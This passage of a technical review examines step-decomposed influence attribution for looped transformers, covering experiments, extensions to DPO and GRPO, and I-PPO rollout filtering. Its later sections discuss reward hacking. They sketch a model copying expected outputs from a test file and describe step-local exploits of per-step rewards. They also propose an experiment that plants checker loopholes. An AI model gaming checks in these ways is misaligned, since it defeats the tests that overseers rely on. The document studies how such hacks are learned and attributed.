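- **The training-side score** splits the training gradient instead: Σₖ ηₖ φₛ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′). It estimates how much of the influence came from loop step s of the computation on the training example.
- **The matrix** splits both gradients: Σₖ ηₖ φₛ(wₖ, z) · φₜ(wₖ, z′). With 32 loop steps on each side, it has 1,024 entries. Adding up the entries over s gives the test-side score for loop step t, and adding them up over t gives the training-side score for loop step s.

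The researchers' code library, *Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI)* (2026), can output the matrix, but the paper's experiments use only test-side scores.

Kaissis and colleagues chose TracIn partly because they saw no equally clear way to split influence functions. But the test-side split seems to carry over to them. An influence function also ends by multiplying a predicted weight change by the test gradient, and a researcher can replace that gradient with φₜ. The same substitution works for any method that predicts a change in the shared weights, including one that follows AdamW. This follows from the algebra but is untested.

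### Compressing gradients during backpropagation

Storing every φₜ in full takes too much memory. Kaissis and colleagues tested the method's efficiency on a looped model with 135 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the recurrent block. With 32 loop steps, a single example would require storing about 3.2 billion numbers, so they compress each φₜ into a much shorter list, called a sketch.

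The simplest sketch randomly flips the signs of the gradient's entries, assigns the entries to random bins, and sums each bin. Min and colleagues used a similar compression for reward models. If two gradients go through the same sign flips and bins, the dot product of their sketches equals, on average, the dot product of the originals, because entries that share a bin are as likely to raise the result as to lower it.

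This method must compute the full gradient before compressing it. SDI uses a version called TensorSketch that avoids this. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is made by multiplying every activation entering the matrix by every entry of the signal coming back from the loss. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million such products, but they come from only 2,000 numbers. TensorSketch compresses the activations and the signal separately, then combines the results into the same sketch that compressing all the products would give. It does this during backpropagation, so the full gradient for each example never has to be held in memory.

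With 2,048 bins for each of the model's 48 weight arrays, a loop step takes about 98,000 numbers instead of 100 million. On a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, the largest feasible batch rose from 4 examples to 40. The relative error was about 3.9% for SDI and 2.2% for TracIn. The error falls with the square root of the number of bins, so halving the error requires four times as many bins.

These figures may understate the error for the scores a developer cares about. The test used random token sequences and compared each batch with itself, so the results included every example's influence on itself. Those scores are usually the largest and count most in this measure of error. The paper's theoretical bound also depends on the lengths of the gradients, not on the score. With 2,048 bins, the typical error can be up to 5.4% of the product of the two lengths. If two gradients are nearly at right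 angles, an error of that size would be larger than the score.

### Parity

In the first experiment, a model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It applies a single layer in a loop, once per digit, and then answers. After training on strings of up to 21 digits, it answered correctly on every 40-digit test string.

They computed SDI scores for the 40-digit string 0101… and summed them over 512 training examples. The total rose and fell every four loop steps. The model's preference for the correct answer had the same four-step cycle, and its sharp increases came one loop step after the peaks in SDI. This led the researchers to examine the hidden states, which cycled through four clusters. They then replaced the model's final readout with a simple proxy that finds the nearest cluster and looks up its answer in a table built from 256 alternating strings. The proxy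 was right on all the other alternating strings and on about 93% of the 40-digit test set, where guessing would get 50%.

The period of four may come from the test string. The running count of 1s in 0101… is even, odd, odd, even, then repeats. If the model handles one digit per loop step, any method of tracking parity would repeat every four steps on this string. On a string of 1s, the running count alternates between odd and even, so the period should be two. The researchers examined only alternating strings in this way, so this prediction is untested.

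The proxy is also weaker evidence than its 93% accuracy suggests. The transformer still runs all 40 loop steps, and the rule only interprets the final state, which must already contain the parity for the model to answer correctly. The accuracy shows that the final states for most other strings lie near the right clusters, but not that the model passes through four states in order on those strings. And because the scores were summed over all the training examples, the experiment didn't identify any example that taught the model to compute parity.

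### Sudoku

The second experiment used 10,000 Sudoku puzzles, with difficulty measured by the number of blank cells. The researchers trained a small looped transformer on the easiest 80% and tested it on the rest. The number of loop steps varied during training, with a mean of 32.

Extra loop steps at test time improved accuracy most on the hardest puzzles. Accuracy levels off at about 64 loop steps according to the paper's text, but at about 32 according to the figure caption. The caption is more plausible because the researchers tested at most 64 loop steps, so they could not have observed a plateau beyond that. The difference matters because they computed SDI over 32 loop steps, which would leave out half of the useful computation if accuracy kept improving up to 64.

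To measure how influence is spread across the loop, they summed the absolute SDI scores of 512 training puzzles at each step and called this sum the SDI energy. The energy fell over the course of the loop, but more slowly for harder test puzzles, which they interpret as a sign that later steps matter more for those puzzles. The table shows the share of the energy in the second half of the loop (steps 17 to 32).

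| Test puzzles | Easy training puzzles | Hard training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 46–47 blanks | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| 49–50 blanks | 24.3% | 25.3% |

The late share is only about one percentage point larger for hard training puzzles than for easy ones. This gap is statistically significant but probably too small to matter in practice, for example to a developer selecting training puzzles by their late share.

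Harder test puzzles differ from easier ones by even less, 0.3 to 0.4 points. So the harder puzzles' higher energy late in the loop probably reflects higher energy at most loop steps more than a shift towards later steps. But all the test puzzles come from the hardest fifth of the dataset, so a wider range of difficulty might show a larger effect.

Kaissis and colleagues also found that training puzzles with more influence on themselves, a common proxy for memorisation, tended to have more influence on test puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.919. Both quantities grow with the size of a puzzle's gradient, so we should expect a strong correlation even if memorising a puzzle does nothing to help the model solve others. Gradient size was also a confound in BehaviorTrace.

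### The last loop step in a chat model

The third experiment used the 328-million-parameter chat model described above, a looped version of the open-source model Nanochat. The researchers measured how training examples influenced the model's loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using between 2 and 16 loop steps. Whatever the number of steps, influence grew almost exponentially over the loop, and the last step usually accounted for at least half of the total. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal "loop step counter" that signals when the last steps have arrived.

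A simpler explanation is that the signal from the loss fades as it travels backwards. Backpropagation starts at the output, so the signal always reaches the last loop step first, whatever that step's number. If every loop step halves the signal and the steps' contributions are otherwise alike, the last one accounts for 53% of the total with four loop steps and 50% with 16. The one-number example above has no counter, yet it shows the same concentration.

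The training method may also be responsible. Backpropagating through every loop step takes a lot of memory, so developers of looped models often use truncated backpropagation, which covers only the last few steps. For the chat model, it covered the last four. Kaissis and colleagues recomputed the scores with full backpropagation, which removes truncation from the measurement but doesn't undo its effect on the weights. It may also make the scores less faithful to the training run, because TracIn is supposed to use the gradients that updated the model, which were truncated. Truncation could explain why influence is concentrated in the last four loop steps, but it doesn't directly explain why one step has half of it.

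*How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (Merin, 2026) is the closest independent comparison. It measures the same per-step gradients in nine other looped models but doesn't compute influence scores. For each model, Merin calculated the size of the gradient component lost when backpropagation covers only the last loop step, relative to the size of the whole gradient. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

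| Model | Loop steps covered in training | Gradient lost |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (two converted versions) | Last 4 | 30–32% |
| Parcae (three sizes) | Last half | 80–82% |
| Huginn | Last 8 | 90% |
| Ouro | Apparently all 4 | 92% |

The parts of the gradient can point in different directions, so a loss of 90% doesn't mean that the last loop step accounts for 10% of it. Still, truncated training doesn't always concentrate the gradient in the last loop step, since Huginn and Parcae lose most of their gradient. The SmolLM2 models follow the same published conversion recipe as the chat model, and their gradients are the most concentrated. In these two models, the backward signal shrinks to a little over a third of its size with each loop step.

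Two more of Merin's results count against truncation as the whole explanation. Fine-tuning with full backpropagation reduced the lost share in three of four models, by 7 to 22 percentage points within 300 training steps, so the last loop steps can become more important without any truncation. Fine-tuning through only the last two loop steps had a similar but somewhat smaller effect. The lost share also hardly changes with the number of loop steps once there are many, which matches the pattern in the chat model. Merin attributes this to the hidden states having settled.

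*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the hidden states of looped language models tend to approach a fixed point, a state that another loop step leaves unchanged. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) explains that if the loop also shrinks small differences between states, the full gradient is a series of ever smaller terms. In that case, a developer can drop the later terms with little effect on the gradient, because they are already small before truncation.

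A settled state is the same after every loop step, so it can't contain a counter. The chat model's accuracy on GSM8K stops improving after four loop steps, as we would expect if its states had settled by then. Kaissis and colleagues instead see the plateau as support for the counter. Measuring how much the states change after the fourth loop step could decide between these explanations. Comparing SDI scores for models that differ only in how many loop steps their training covered could isolate the effect of truncation. Xiong and colleagues have already trained many such models, in a study of nearly 600 training runs about how best to allocate compute.

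Settling also makes a large score harder to interpret. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once the state has reached a fixed point, skipping later loop steps leaves the output unchanged. A developer could therefore remove the last loop step, which has half of the influence, and get the same answer. The step before it would then become the last and take over its large share. So a high score for the last loop step doesn't prove that the model does its reasoning there.

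### Comparing step numbers

Kaissis and colleagues acknowledge that loop step numbers don't always match across examples, particularly if the number of steps varies during training. The mismatch can also occur within one text. In Huginn, different tokens settle after different numbers of loop steps, so at step 10 some may have settled while others are still changing. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* shows that a later token can settle before an earlier one.

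It can also occur between models. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. The result of link 6 appeared after loop step 6 in one trained model but after step 8 in another, where the result of link 7 appeared only after steps 10 to 12. Averaging SDI scores by step number could therefore mix different stages of the computation. Counting loop steps backwards from the point where each token's state settles might fix this, but it is untested.

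SDI scores also combine all training steps into one sum over checkpoints. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict that an example's influence can change sign as a model learns, and confirm such shifts in a toy model. An example that helped early in training and hurt later could therefore have an SDI score near zero at every loop step. Keeping the checkpoints separate would reveal this and requires no extra gradients.

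### Would removing the examples change the model?

Like TracIn, SDI is inaccurate under momentum and adaptive optimisers. Kaissis and colleagues also state that SDI measures how well gradients align and cannot by itself establish that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. They did not retrain a model without the highest-scoring examples in any of their three experiments.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan ran this kind of test for a related method. They used influence functions to trace attention heads with recognisable roles in the Pythia models back to training examples. Removing or adding a small fraction of the high-influence examples significantly changed how these heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples had no effect.

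A test of SDI would need a stricter comparison, because the highest-scoring examples might matter for reasons that TracIn already captures. A researcher could choose two groups of training puzzles with the same TracIn scores, one with mostly early influence and the other with mostly late influence, and retrain the Sudoku model without each group in turn. If the timing is meaningful, removing the late group should reduce the benefit of extra loop steps more. The researcher would have to choose the groups by timing scores rather than difficulty, because the late shares above differ so little between easy and hard puzzles. Kaissis and colleagues propose extending SDI to preference pairs and rewarded rollouts, where this test would take more resources because the data can change with the model.

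## What could step-resolved influence show about preference pairs and rewarded rollouts?

Kaissis and colleagues end their paper with two proposals for using Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI). The first is to score preference pairs by loop step, to learn whether preference data mainly shapes early steps, which they associate with following instructions, or late steps, which they associate with reasoning and refinement. The second is to score RLVR rollouts the same way, to find which rollouts and rewards drive improvement at particular steps and to diagnose "step-local reward hacking", a term they don't define. Each proposal is about a sentence long, and nobody appears to have published a test of either.

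The formulas below extend SDI to DPO and GRPO. They are a new derivation from the gradients of the two methods, not a result from Kaissis and colleagues, and they have not been tested experimentally. The algebra is simple, but it is less clear how to interpret the resulting numbers.

### Dividing a preference pair's gradient

In a looped transformer, the gradient of any response's log-likelihood is a sum over loop steps. Write g⁺ₜ and g⁻ₜ for the parts that come from loop step t for the chosen and rejected responses. Substituting these sums into the DPO gradient gives the pair's gradient at loop step t:

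φₜ(d) = −β · σ(−βm) · (g⁺ₜ − g⁻ₜ)

The margin m depends only on the final log-likelihoods, so the same scalar weight β · σ(−βm) applies to every loop step. For the recurrent block's weights, summing φₜ(d) over the loop steps gives the full gradient ∇ℓ(d).

Let the target f be the log-probability of some behaviour, such as a hack, and let ψₜ be the part of its gradient that comes from loop step t. SDI's test-side and training-side scores for the pair are then:

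- **By loop step of the tested response:** −Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, d) · ψₜ(wₖ). This uses the pair's whole gradient, so φₜ(d) isn't needed.
- **By loop step of the training pair:** −Σₖ ηₖ φₛ(wₖ, d) · ∇f(wₖ).

In both cases, a positive score means that training on the pair makes the behaviour more likely, and the scores add up to the TracIn score. We need the first version to find out whether preference data shapes early or late loop steps, because that question is about the tested response. The two versions can give different answers because the loop steps share their weights. An update that comes from loop step 1 on a training pair can have most of its effect at loop step 4 on a new prompt, whereas in an ordinary transformer, an update computed at layer 3 changes only layer 3.

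If the early loop steps process the chosen and rejected responses in much the same way, the subtraction in φₜ(d) nearly cancels their gradients at those steps, and the pair's gradient comes mostly from late loop steps. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response has no such cancellation. As a first test, a researcher could compare how the preference gradient and the fine-tuning gradient are divided across loop steps on the same data, without retraining anything.

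### Dividing a rollout's gradient

GRPO works token by token. Let gᵢⱼₜ be the part of the gradient of token j's log-probability, in rollout i, that comes from loop step t. For a group of G rollouts, the gradient at loop step t is

φₜ = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gᵢⱼₜ

where |yᵢ| is the length of the rollout. The coefficient aᵢⱼ is the advantage Aᵢ times the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. If clipping applies to the token, the coefficient is 0. Clipping depends on the final output, so a clipped token drops out at every loop step at once. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, points out that the ratio is exactly 1 if the developer makes only one update per batch. In that case no token is clipped, and the coefficient is simply the advantage.

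A KL penalty also depends on the model only through its final output, so its gradient divides in the same way. If the penalty is half the squared difference between the token's log-probabilities under the reference model and the current model, as in a similar term that Zhang uses, it adds β times that difference to the coefficient. When all the rewards in a group are equal, any influence comes from the penalty's pull towards the reference model. A researcher studying what the model learned from the reward should report the penalty's influence separately.

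The correction for removing a rollout from a GRPO group also works for step-resolved influence, because the recomputed advantages are only coefficients and apply at every loop step.

The formula assumes that the training loss uses only the last loop step's prediction. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) introduces RLTT, a method that makes a prediction after every loop step and rewards all of them. Each prediction sends gradients to its own loop step and all earlier ones, so with four loop steps, step 1 receives gradients from four predictions and step 4 from only one. A training-side division would therefore put more weight on early loop steps under RLTT than under GRPO, even if the rollouts were identical.

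### Two pairs with the same total

Suppose a looped model uses four loop steps, and the target is the log-probability of a hack minus that of an honest response to the same prompt. Two preference pairs have these scores, divided by loop step of the tested responses:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total | Total ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
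| Pair B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

TracIn can't tell the pairs apart. Each raises the odds of the hack against the honest response by a factor of about 1.2. But if the model used the updated weights only in loop steps 1 and 2, pair A would raise the odds by a factor of about 12, and if it used them only in steps 3 and 4, pair A would lower the odds by a factor of about 10. (A single pair would rarely have so large an effect, and a first-order estimate would be poor if it did.)

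The division affects how far a developer should trust each pair's total, but not which pair to remove. Removing either pair lowers the target by about 0.2, and the early part of pair A can't be removed on its own. But if the true effect at loop step 1 were 10% smaller than its score, pair A's total would fall from 0.2 to 0, while pair B's would fall only to 0.195, so a developer should be more careful about acting on pair A's total.

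The scores for steps 1 and 2 include everything that steps 3 and 4 later do with the hidden state, so we also can't conclude that pair A would add 2.5 to the target if the model stopped after two loop steps. The researcher has to recompute the scores for a shorter loop.

### What the scores leave out

SDI doesn't differentiate through the verifier, the program that sets the reward. The reward enters through the advantage, which is the same for every loop step, so the scores can't show which step led to the reward. If the verifier has a bug and accepts a hard-coded answer, the step scores show where training on that rollout changed the computation, but they contain no information about the bug.

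**The choice of earlier tokens.** Suppose the model opens a test file and then copies the expected outputs. The log-probability of the copied outputs treats the earlier tokens as given, because gradients can't pass through the discrete sampling step. If the target covers only the copied outputs, the score omits any effect on the decision to open the file. If the target covers the whole response, the score includes a term for that decision but still doesn't credit it for making the copying possible.

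Training on a rollout changes what the model generates later. TracIn-style scores omit this sampling effect, but RL-IF, the method of Liu and colleagues, includes it. A researcher could split the RL-IF score by loop step, either by replacing the target's gradient with ψₜ or by starting from one loop step's part of the rollout's gradient. Both versions are untested.

### Late peaks without a hack

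If a hack's influence peaks at the last loop step, the peak may have nothing to do with hacking. In the chat model that Kaissis and colleagues studied, the last loop step usually accounted for at least half of the influence on ordinary mathematics problems. *Loop-μP* (2026) gives another reason for caution, though it measured hidden states rather than influence. In models trained with four loop steps, neighbouring steps among the first three changed the hidden state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.70, while the change at the last step had a weak or negative correlation with the rest.

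The developer therefore needs an honest response to the same prompt as a baseline, with a similar length and average log-probability per token. Subtracting the baseline's scores from the hack's may not be enough. Suppose a hack scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 over four loop steps, and the honest response scores half as much at each step. The differences are 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, which still peak at the last step. But both responses have 60% of their influence in that step, so the hack's influence is larger but has the same timing.

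Comparing shares avoids this problem, but the shares should use absolute values. Pair A's score at loop step 1 is a useless 1,000% of its signed total, but 42% of the sum of its absolute scores.

This baseline allows two definitions of a step-local hack. Under the weaker definition, a few loop steps have a much larger share of the influence for the hack than for the matched honest response. Under the stronger one, using the updated weights in only those steps is enough to produce the hack. The stronger definition is better because it describes what the model does, and a researcher can test it without trusting any influence score.

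### Tokens and positions in ordinary transformers

Most language models don't have loop steps, but a researcher can still divide influence along the text, either by the output token whose loss the gradient comes from or by the position where the model applied its weights. The two are easy to confuse. Within each loop step, Kaissis and colleagues add up contributions of the second kind from every token position.

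The two differ because attention lets the loss on one token depend on computations at earlier positions. In this invented example, a training item has a total influence of 1.0 on a hacked solution, which consists of a comment followed by code.

| Loss taken on | Weights applied in the prompt | Weights applied in the comment | Weights applied in the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
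| Code | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The code accounts for 80% of the influence when we divide it by output token. When we divide the same influence by position, 60% is in the prompt, perhaps because training changed how the model reads a test file there. The breakdown by output token has no row for the prompt because the target contains no loss on prompt tokens, so a researcher who used only that breakdown could not trace influence to how the model reads the prompt.

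Nautiyal's gradient of only the planted word was a division by output token, and it was the only measurement that gave a clear signal on all three seeds. Output tokens are therefore a reasonable place to start. Dividing by position would need extra code to separate the contributions during backpropagation, but the total would be the same.

### Reinforcement learning of looped models so far

The second proposal assumes that developers can train looped models with reinforcement learning, and early results were poor. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models that apply the same stack of layers four times. After supervised fine-tuning on about 8.3 million examples, its developers tried RLVR with GRPO and with DAPO, a related algorithm, but neither gave a significant improvement.

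Part of the difficulty was that standard software for generating rollouts doesn't support Ouro's ability to stop looping early on easy tokens. The developers first generated every token with four loop steps, then computed the loss as if the model had stopped earlier, but training with this mismatch didn't help. When they used four loop steps for both, training ran normally, but the resulting model still didn't beat the fine-tuned one. The developers suggest that such small models may have had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

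Williams and Tureci instead blame GRPO for rewarding only the last loop step's prediction. They report that RLTT clearly outperformed GRPO on Ouro models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Zhang ran their released code on the smaller model and found the opposite. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from both papers' published results, on the three benchmarks they share (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2026).

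| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Williams and Tureci | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.4% | 59.8% |
| GRPO | 36.9% | 60.9% |
| RLTT | 42.6% | 49.1% |

The limit on response length probably explains much of this disagreement. Williams and Tureci allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, while Zhang allowed 16,384. Training responses in Zhang's GRPO run averaged more than 8,500 tokens, so a limit of 3,072 would cut off many answers. RLTT shortens responses, which helps a lot under a tight limit but much less under a generous one.

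The training setups also differed in that Williams and Tureci include a KL penalty in their objective, while Zhang used none. In Zhang's run, the entropy (spread) of the first loop step's predictions fell to 23% of its starting value under RLTT but hardly changed under GRPO. A KL penalty might have limited this drop.

Zhang's own method adds a term to GRPO that pulls the model towards an exaggerated version of the difference between its predictions at the first and last loop steps. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 64.2% with this method, and to 62.3% with GRPO alone. These results come from one seed and one model size, and four of the five benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the gain of about one point from GRPO alone could easily be chance.

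GRPO produced a much larger gain when the model started from a lower accuracy. *ScaleRLT* (Lu, Ni and Li, 2026) trained Ouro-1.4B, the version without the final fine-tuning, for 100 updates and raised its accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems from 34% to 90%. This fits the explanation that the fine-tuned models had little room to improve. However, Ouro's developers had measured the same model at 78.9% on GSM8K under different test conditions, so much of the rise may come from learning to answer in the expected format and length.

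Lu and colleagues also tried a scheme that uses less compute, predicting most tokens after two loop steps and only every fourth token after four. Accuracy rose from 23% to 82%. This scheme would make step scores harder to compare, because the loss on a token predicted after two loop steps has no gradient at steps 3 and 4, whatever the token is. The model still runs those steps at that position because later tokens attend to the results, so steps 3 and 4 could have influence through the later tokens.

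*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) gives each loop step its own reward. The reward after loop step k is the log-probability of the correct next token, minus its log-probability under a slowly updated copy of the model, minus a penalty for using more loop steps than the copy needed. In Ouro-2.6B, this reduced average loop steps on hard tokens from 3.51 to 2.28, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.4%.

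A reward like this could allow a step-local exploit. If the correct token's log-probability is −1.2 after loop step 1 and −1.0 after step 4, and each extra step carries a penalty of 0.1, the model gets 0.1 more reward by stopping after step 1, even though its prediction is worse. That may be acceptable, but a badly chosen penalty would teach the model to stop too early. Tang and colleagues reduce the penalty on difficult tokens for this reason. Under GRPO, by contrast, the reward does not distinguish between loop steps.

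### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies measure accuracy and efficiency, so testing the second proposal requires planting a reward hack. The test should show whether step scores contain causal information that the total does not. One possible design follows.

1. **Plant two loopholes.** Train Ouro-1.4B with GRPO on short arithmetic problems, with four loop steps for every token and one update per batch. On some prompts, the checker also accepts a code word. In the shallow loophole, the prompt states the code word directly. In the deep one, the model has to follow a chain of links to find it. The model must answer without written reasoning, since otherwise it could follow the links in text instead of in the loop.
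2. **Save everything.** Keep the text, reward and advantage of every rollout, and a checkpoint for every round. If the model needs a supervised warm-up to discover the loopholes, score the warm-up examples too.
3. **Build the target.** Confirm each hack by changing the code word and checking that the answer changes with it. Match it with an honest response to the same prompt, and use the difference between their log-probabilities.
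4. **Check the step scores directly.** Run the model with weights from after an update in one loop step and weights from before it in the other three. The change in the target should match the score for that loop step. If it doesn't, there is little point in continuing.
5. **Choose the rollouts to remove.** From a window of a few rounds in which hacking was increasing, select the rollouts with the highest total scores. Then, as in the test proposed for the Sudoku model, select two more groups with equal totals, one with mostly early influence and one with mostly late influence. Match these two groups on gradient size and fluency.
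6. **Retrain.** Return to the start of the window, train on its recorded rollouts without the selected group, recompute the advantages, and then let the model generate new data. In separate runs, remove equal numbers of rollouts chosen at random, by gradient size and by fluency.

The window in step 5 keeps the selected rollouts close together in training. If they came from across the whole run, removing the first few would change what the model generated next, and the later ones would never appear.

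The gradient-size control should also include a version for each loop step, because a step with a large gradient will tend to have large scores for every rollout, regardless of what the model learned from it.

The original run, the three selected groups and the three controls make seven conditions, so five seeds for each would require 35 runs. Lu and colleagues report about 72 seconds per update of 256 responses on eight GPUs. At that speed, a run of 100 updates would take about two hours and the whole experiment about three days. Scoring the rollouts would add time, but short answers would make training faster.

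The researcher should write down what each outcome would mean before starting. If removing the rollouts with the highest totals reduces hacking more than any of the three controls does on most seeds, the totals identify rollouts that contributed to the hack. To support the step scores as well, removing the late group should mainly weaken the effect of the trained weights in late loop steps, measured by the weight swap in step 4, and removing the early group should mainly weaken it in early steps. If removing either group produces the same changes, dividing the total by loop step adds nothing useful.

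DPO is a better place to start because the researcher can remove pairs from anywhere in the fixed dataset. The same two loopholes would work if the hacked answer were the chosen response in a small share of the pairs. The main risk in either version is that the rollouts or pairs hardly differ in timing, as with the easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. The researcher might then be unable to form distinct early and late groups, and a developer would lose little by using total influence alone.

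## Can influence locate the point where reasoning fails?

Loop steps divide up the model's hidden computation, but a developer who asks where a model's reasoning fails usually means a line in its written solution. There are two separate questions here: which line contains the error, and which training data made the model likely to write it. Suppose a bag holds 16 red balls and 48 blue ones, and a model works out the probability of drawing a red one:

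1. There are 16 red balls.
2. There are 16 + 48 = 64 balls in total.
3. The probability is 16/64.
4. Cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4.
5. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but line 4 is wrong because cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. On 12/24, the same trick gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

An answer checker gives this solution the same reward as one that divides both numbers by 16, so the reward can't be used to locate the error or to find where the model learned to cancel digits. It can also reinforce the mistake. GRPO gives line 4 the same advantage as every other line, so if some of the other attempts failed, training makes the model more likely to cancel digits again, and this rollout becomes a cause of later errors.

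Solutions that reach the correct final answer despite an earlier error are fairly common. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a language-model judge found errors in 231 of 2,052 mathematics solutions with correct final answers, or 11%. The share ranged from 5% for Qwen and Phi-4 to 16% for Llama. The judge also makes mistakes, and it picked the exact first wrong step in only 85 of 100 solutions with known errors.

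### Filtering rollouts with I-PPO

Shu, Zhang and Hullman, who wrote *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, suggest that influence scores can detect flawed reasoning behind correct answers. They call the scores an approximate process reward, meaning a reward for the quality of the reasoning and not only for the final answer. Their method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), needs a validation set of questions with human-preferred solutions. In each round, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions, and I-PPO then

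1. computes the gradient of the average loss on the validation solutions;
2. takes the dot product of this gradient with each rollout's gradient under the PPO loss;
3. discards rollouts with negative scores;
4. trains on the rest, weighted in proportion to their scores.

The I-PPO experiments covered five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets (three of mathematics, one of physics and one of everyday social reasoning). On average across all 25 combinations, I-PPO raised the share of correct responses by 7.4 percentage points over standard PPO, and majority-vote accuracy by 3.5 points. The largest gain in the share of correct responses was for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, from 55.7% to 68.3%.

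Scoring takes about 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a full round of 512. Rounds get shorter as training goes on because more rollouts have negative scores, and training stops when none have positive scores. For the 1-billion-parameter model on two mathematics datasets, total training time was significantly shorter than with PPO.

The evidence for these gains has two weaknesses. The standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they apparently leave out variation between training runs. I-PPO also uses the human-preferred solutions in every round, while standard PPO doesn't, so PPO with an added supervised loss on those solutions would be a fairer comparison. Still, discarding a random half of the rollouts gave worse results than I-PPO, so the choice of rollouts mattered.

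### What I-PPO discards

To see whether I-PPO removes bad reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the mathematics rollouts with correct answers. "Flawed" in the table below combines two of their categories, wrong steps and nonsensical reasoning. A "shortcut" rollout has correct steps but leaves some out.

| Model | Flawed: discarded | Flawed: kept | Shortcut: discarded | Shortcut: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
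| Rho-1B | 10.8% | 3.6% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.0% | 1.8% | 28.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7% | 0.6% | 25.7% | 13.1% |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9% | 0.6% | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.2% | 0.8% | 27.3% | 11.4% |

Flawed reasoning was roughly two to three times as common in the discarded rollouts, so the scores carry some information about reasoning. But GPT-4o found nothing wrong with 59% to 75% of the discarded rollouts in this group, and most of the rest were shortcuts. For example, one rollout computes the area of a triangle as 12 × 9/2 = 54 without deriving the base and height, a solution many teachers would accept.

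The labels are also unreliable for flaws this rare. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 93 of 100 rollouts, but a 7% error rate is large when only 2% of rollouts are flawed. In three of the four disagreements the researchers print, GPT-4o flagged reasoning that the humans considered correct.

The scores may partly measure style. When the researchers looked for features that distinguish the two groups, they found that rollouts with positive scores tended to show explicit step-by-step arithmetic and a standard final-answer line. A rollout could therefore score well because it is written like the validation solutions.

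### One score for a whole solution

A process reward scores each reasoning step separately, while I-PPO gives the whole rollout a single score. If every token has the same advantage, that score is the sum of the lines' contributions. Suppose the five lines of the solution above contribute 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.3, so I-PPO keeps the rollout and trains the model to cancel digits as in line 4. If line 4 contributed −1.0 instead, the total would be −0.1, and I-PPO would discard the four good lines along with the bad one.

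When the answer is wrong, the negative advantage reverses the sign, so I-PPO tends to discard the solutions that most resemble good reasoning. This makes some sense because, as *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out, a solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps, and PPO would make all of them less likely. But discarding the rollout also removes the penalty for the step that went wrong.

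The researchers compared I-PPO with a real process reward model, a network trained to score each step. Adding Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to PPO worked almost as well as I-PPO in mathematics but failed on physics and social questions, which are outside the reward model's training domain. I-PPO may therefore be a useful substitute where no process reward model exists, but this comparison doesn't show that its scores locate errors.

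Dividing a rollout's influence score by line would be simple, since the rollout's policy gradient is a sum over its tokens. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this for influence functions in supervised fine-tuning. They also scored each sentence by deleting it and measuring how much the training example's score changed. Sentences that tried another approach after the solution had reached the right answer helped, although other researchers regard them as overthinking.

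The target in that study was the log-probability of 100 correct answers, so the scores estimate which parts of the training data helped the model succeed, not which parts taught it an error. They also cover a token's effect only as something the model learns to predict, not as context for later tokens. Kou and colleagues retrained a model on harder mathematics and easier code, as their scores suggested, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 10% to 20%, or from three to six correct answers out of 30. This retraining tests their conclusion about difficulty, not the scores of individual tokens.

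### How much do late tokens matter in preference data?

In preference data, the signal may hardly depend on the later lines of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated both responses in each preference pair after a fixed share of their tokens and trained reward models on what was left. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

| Dataset | Full | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
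|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

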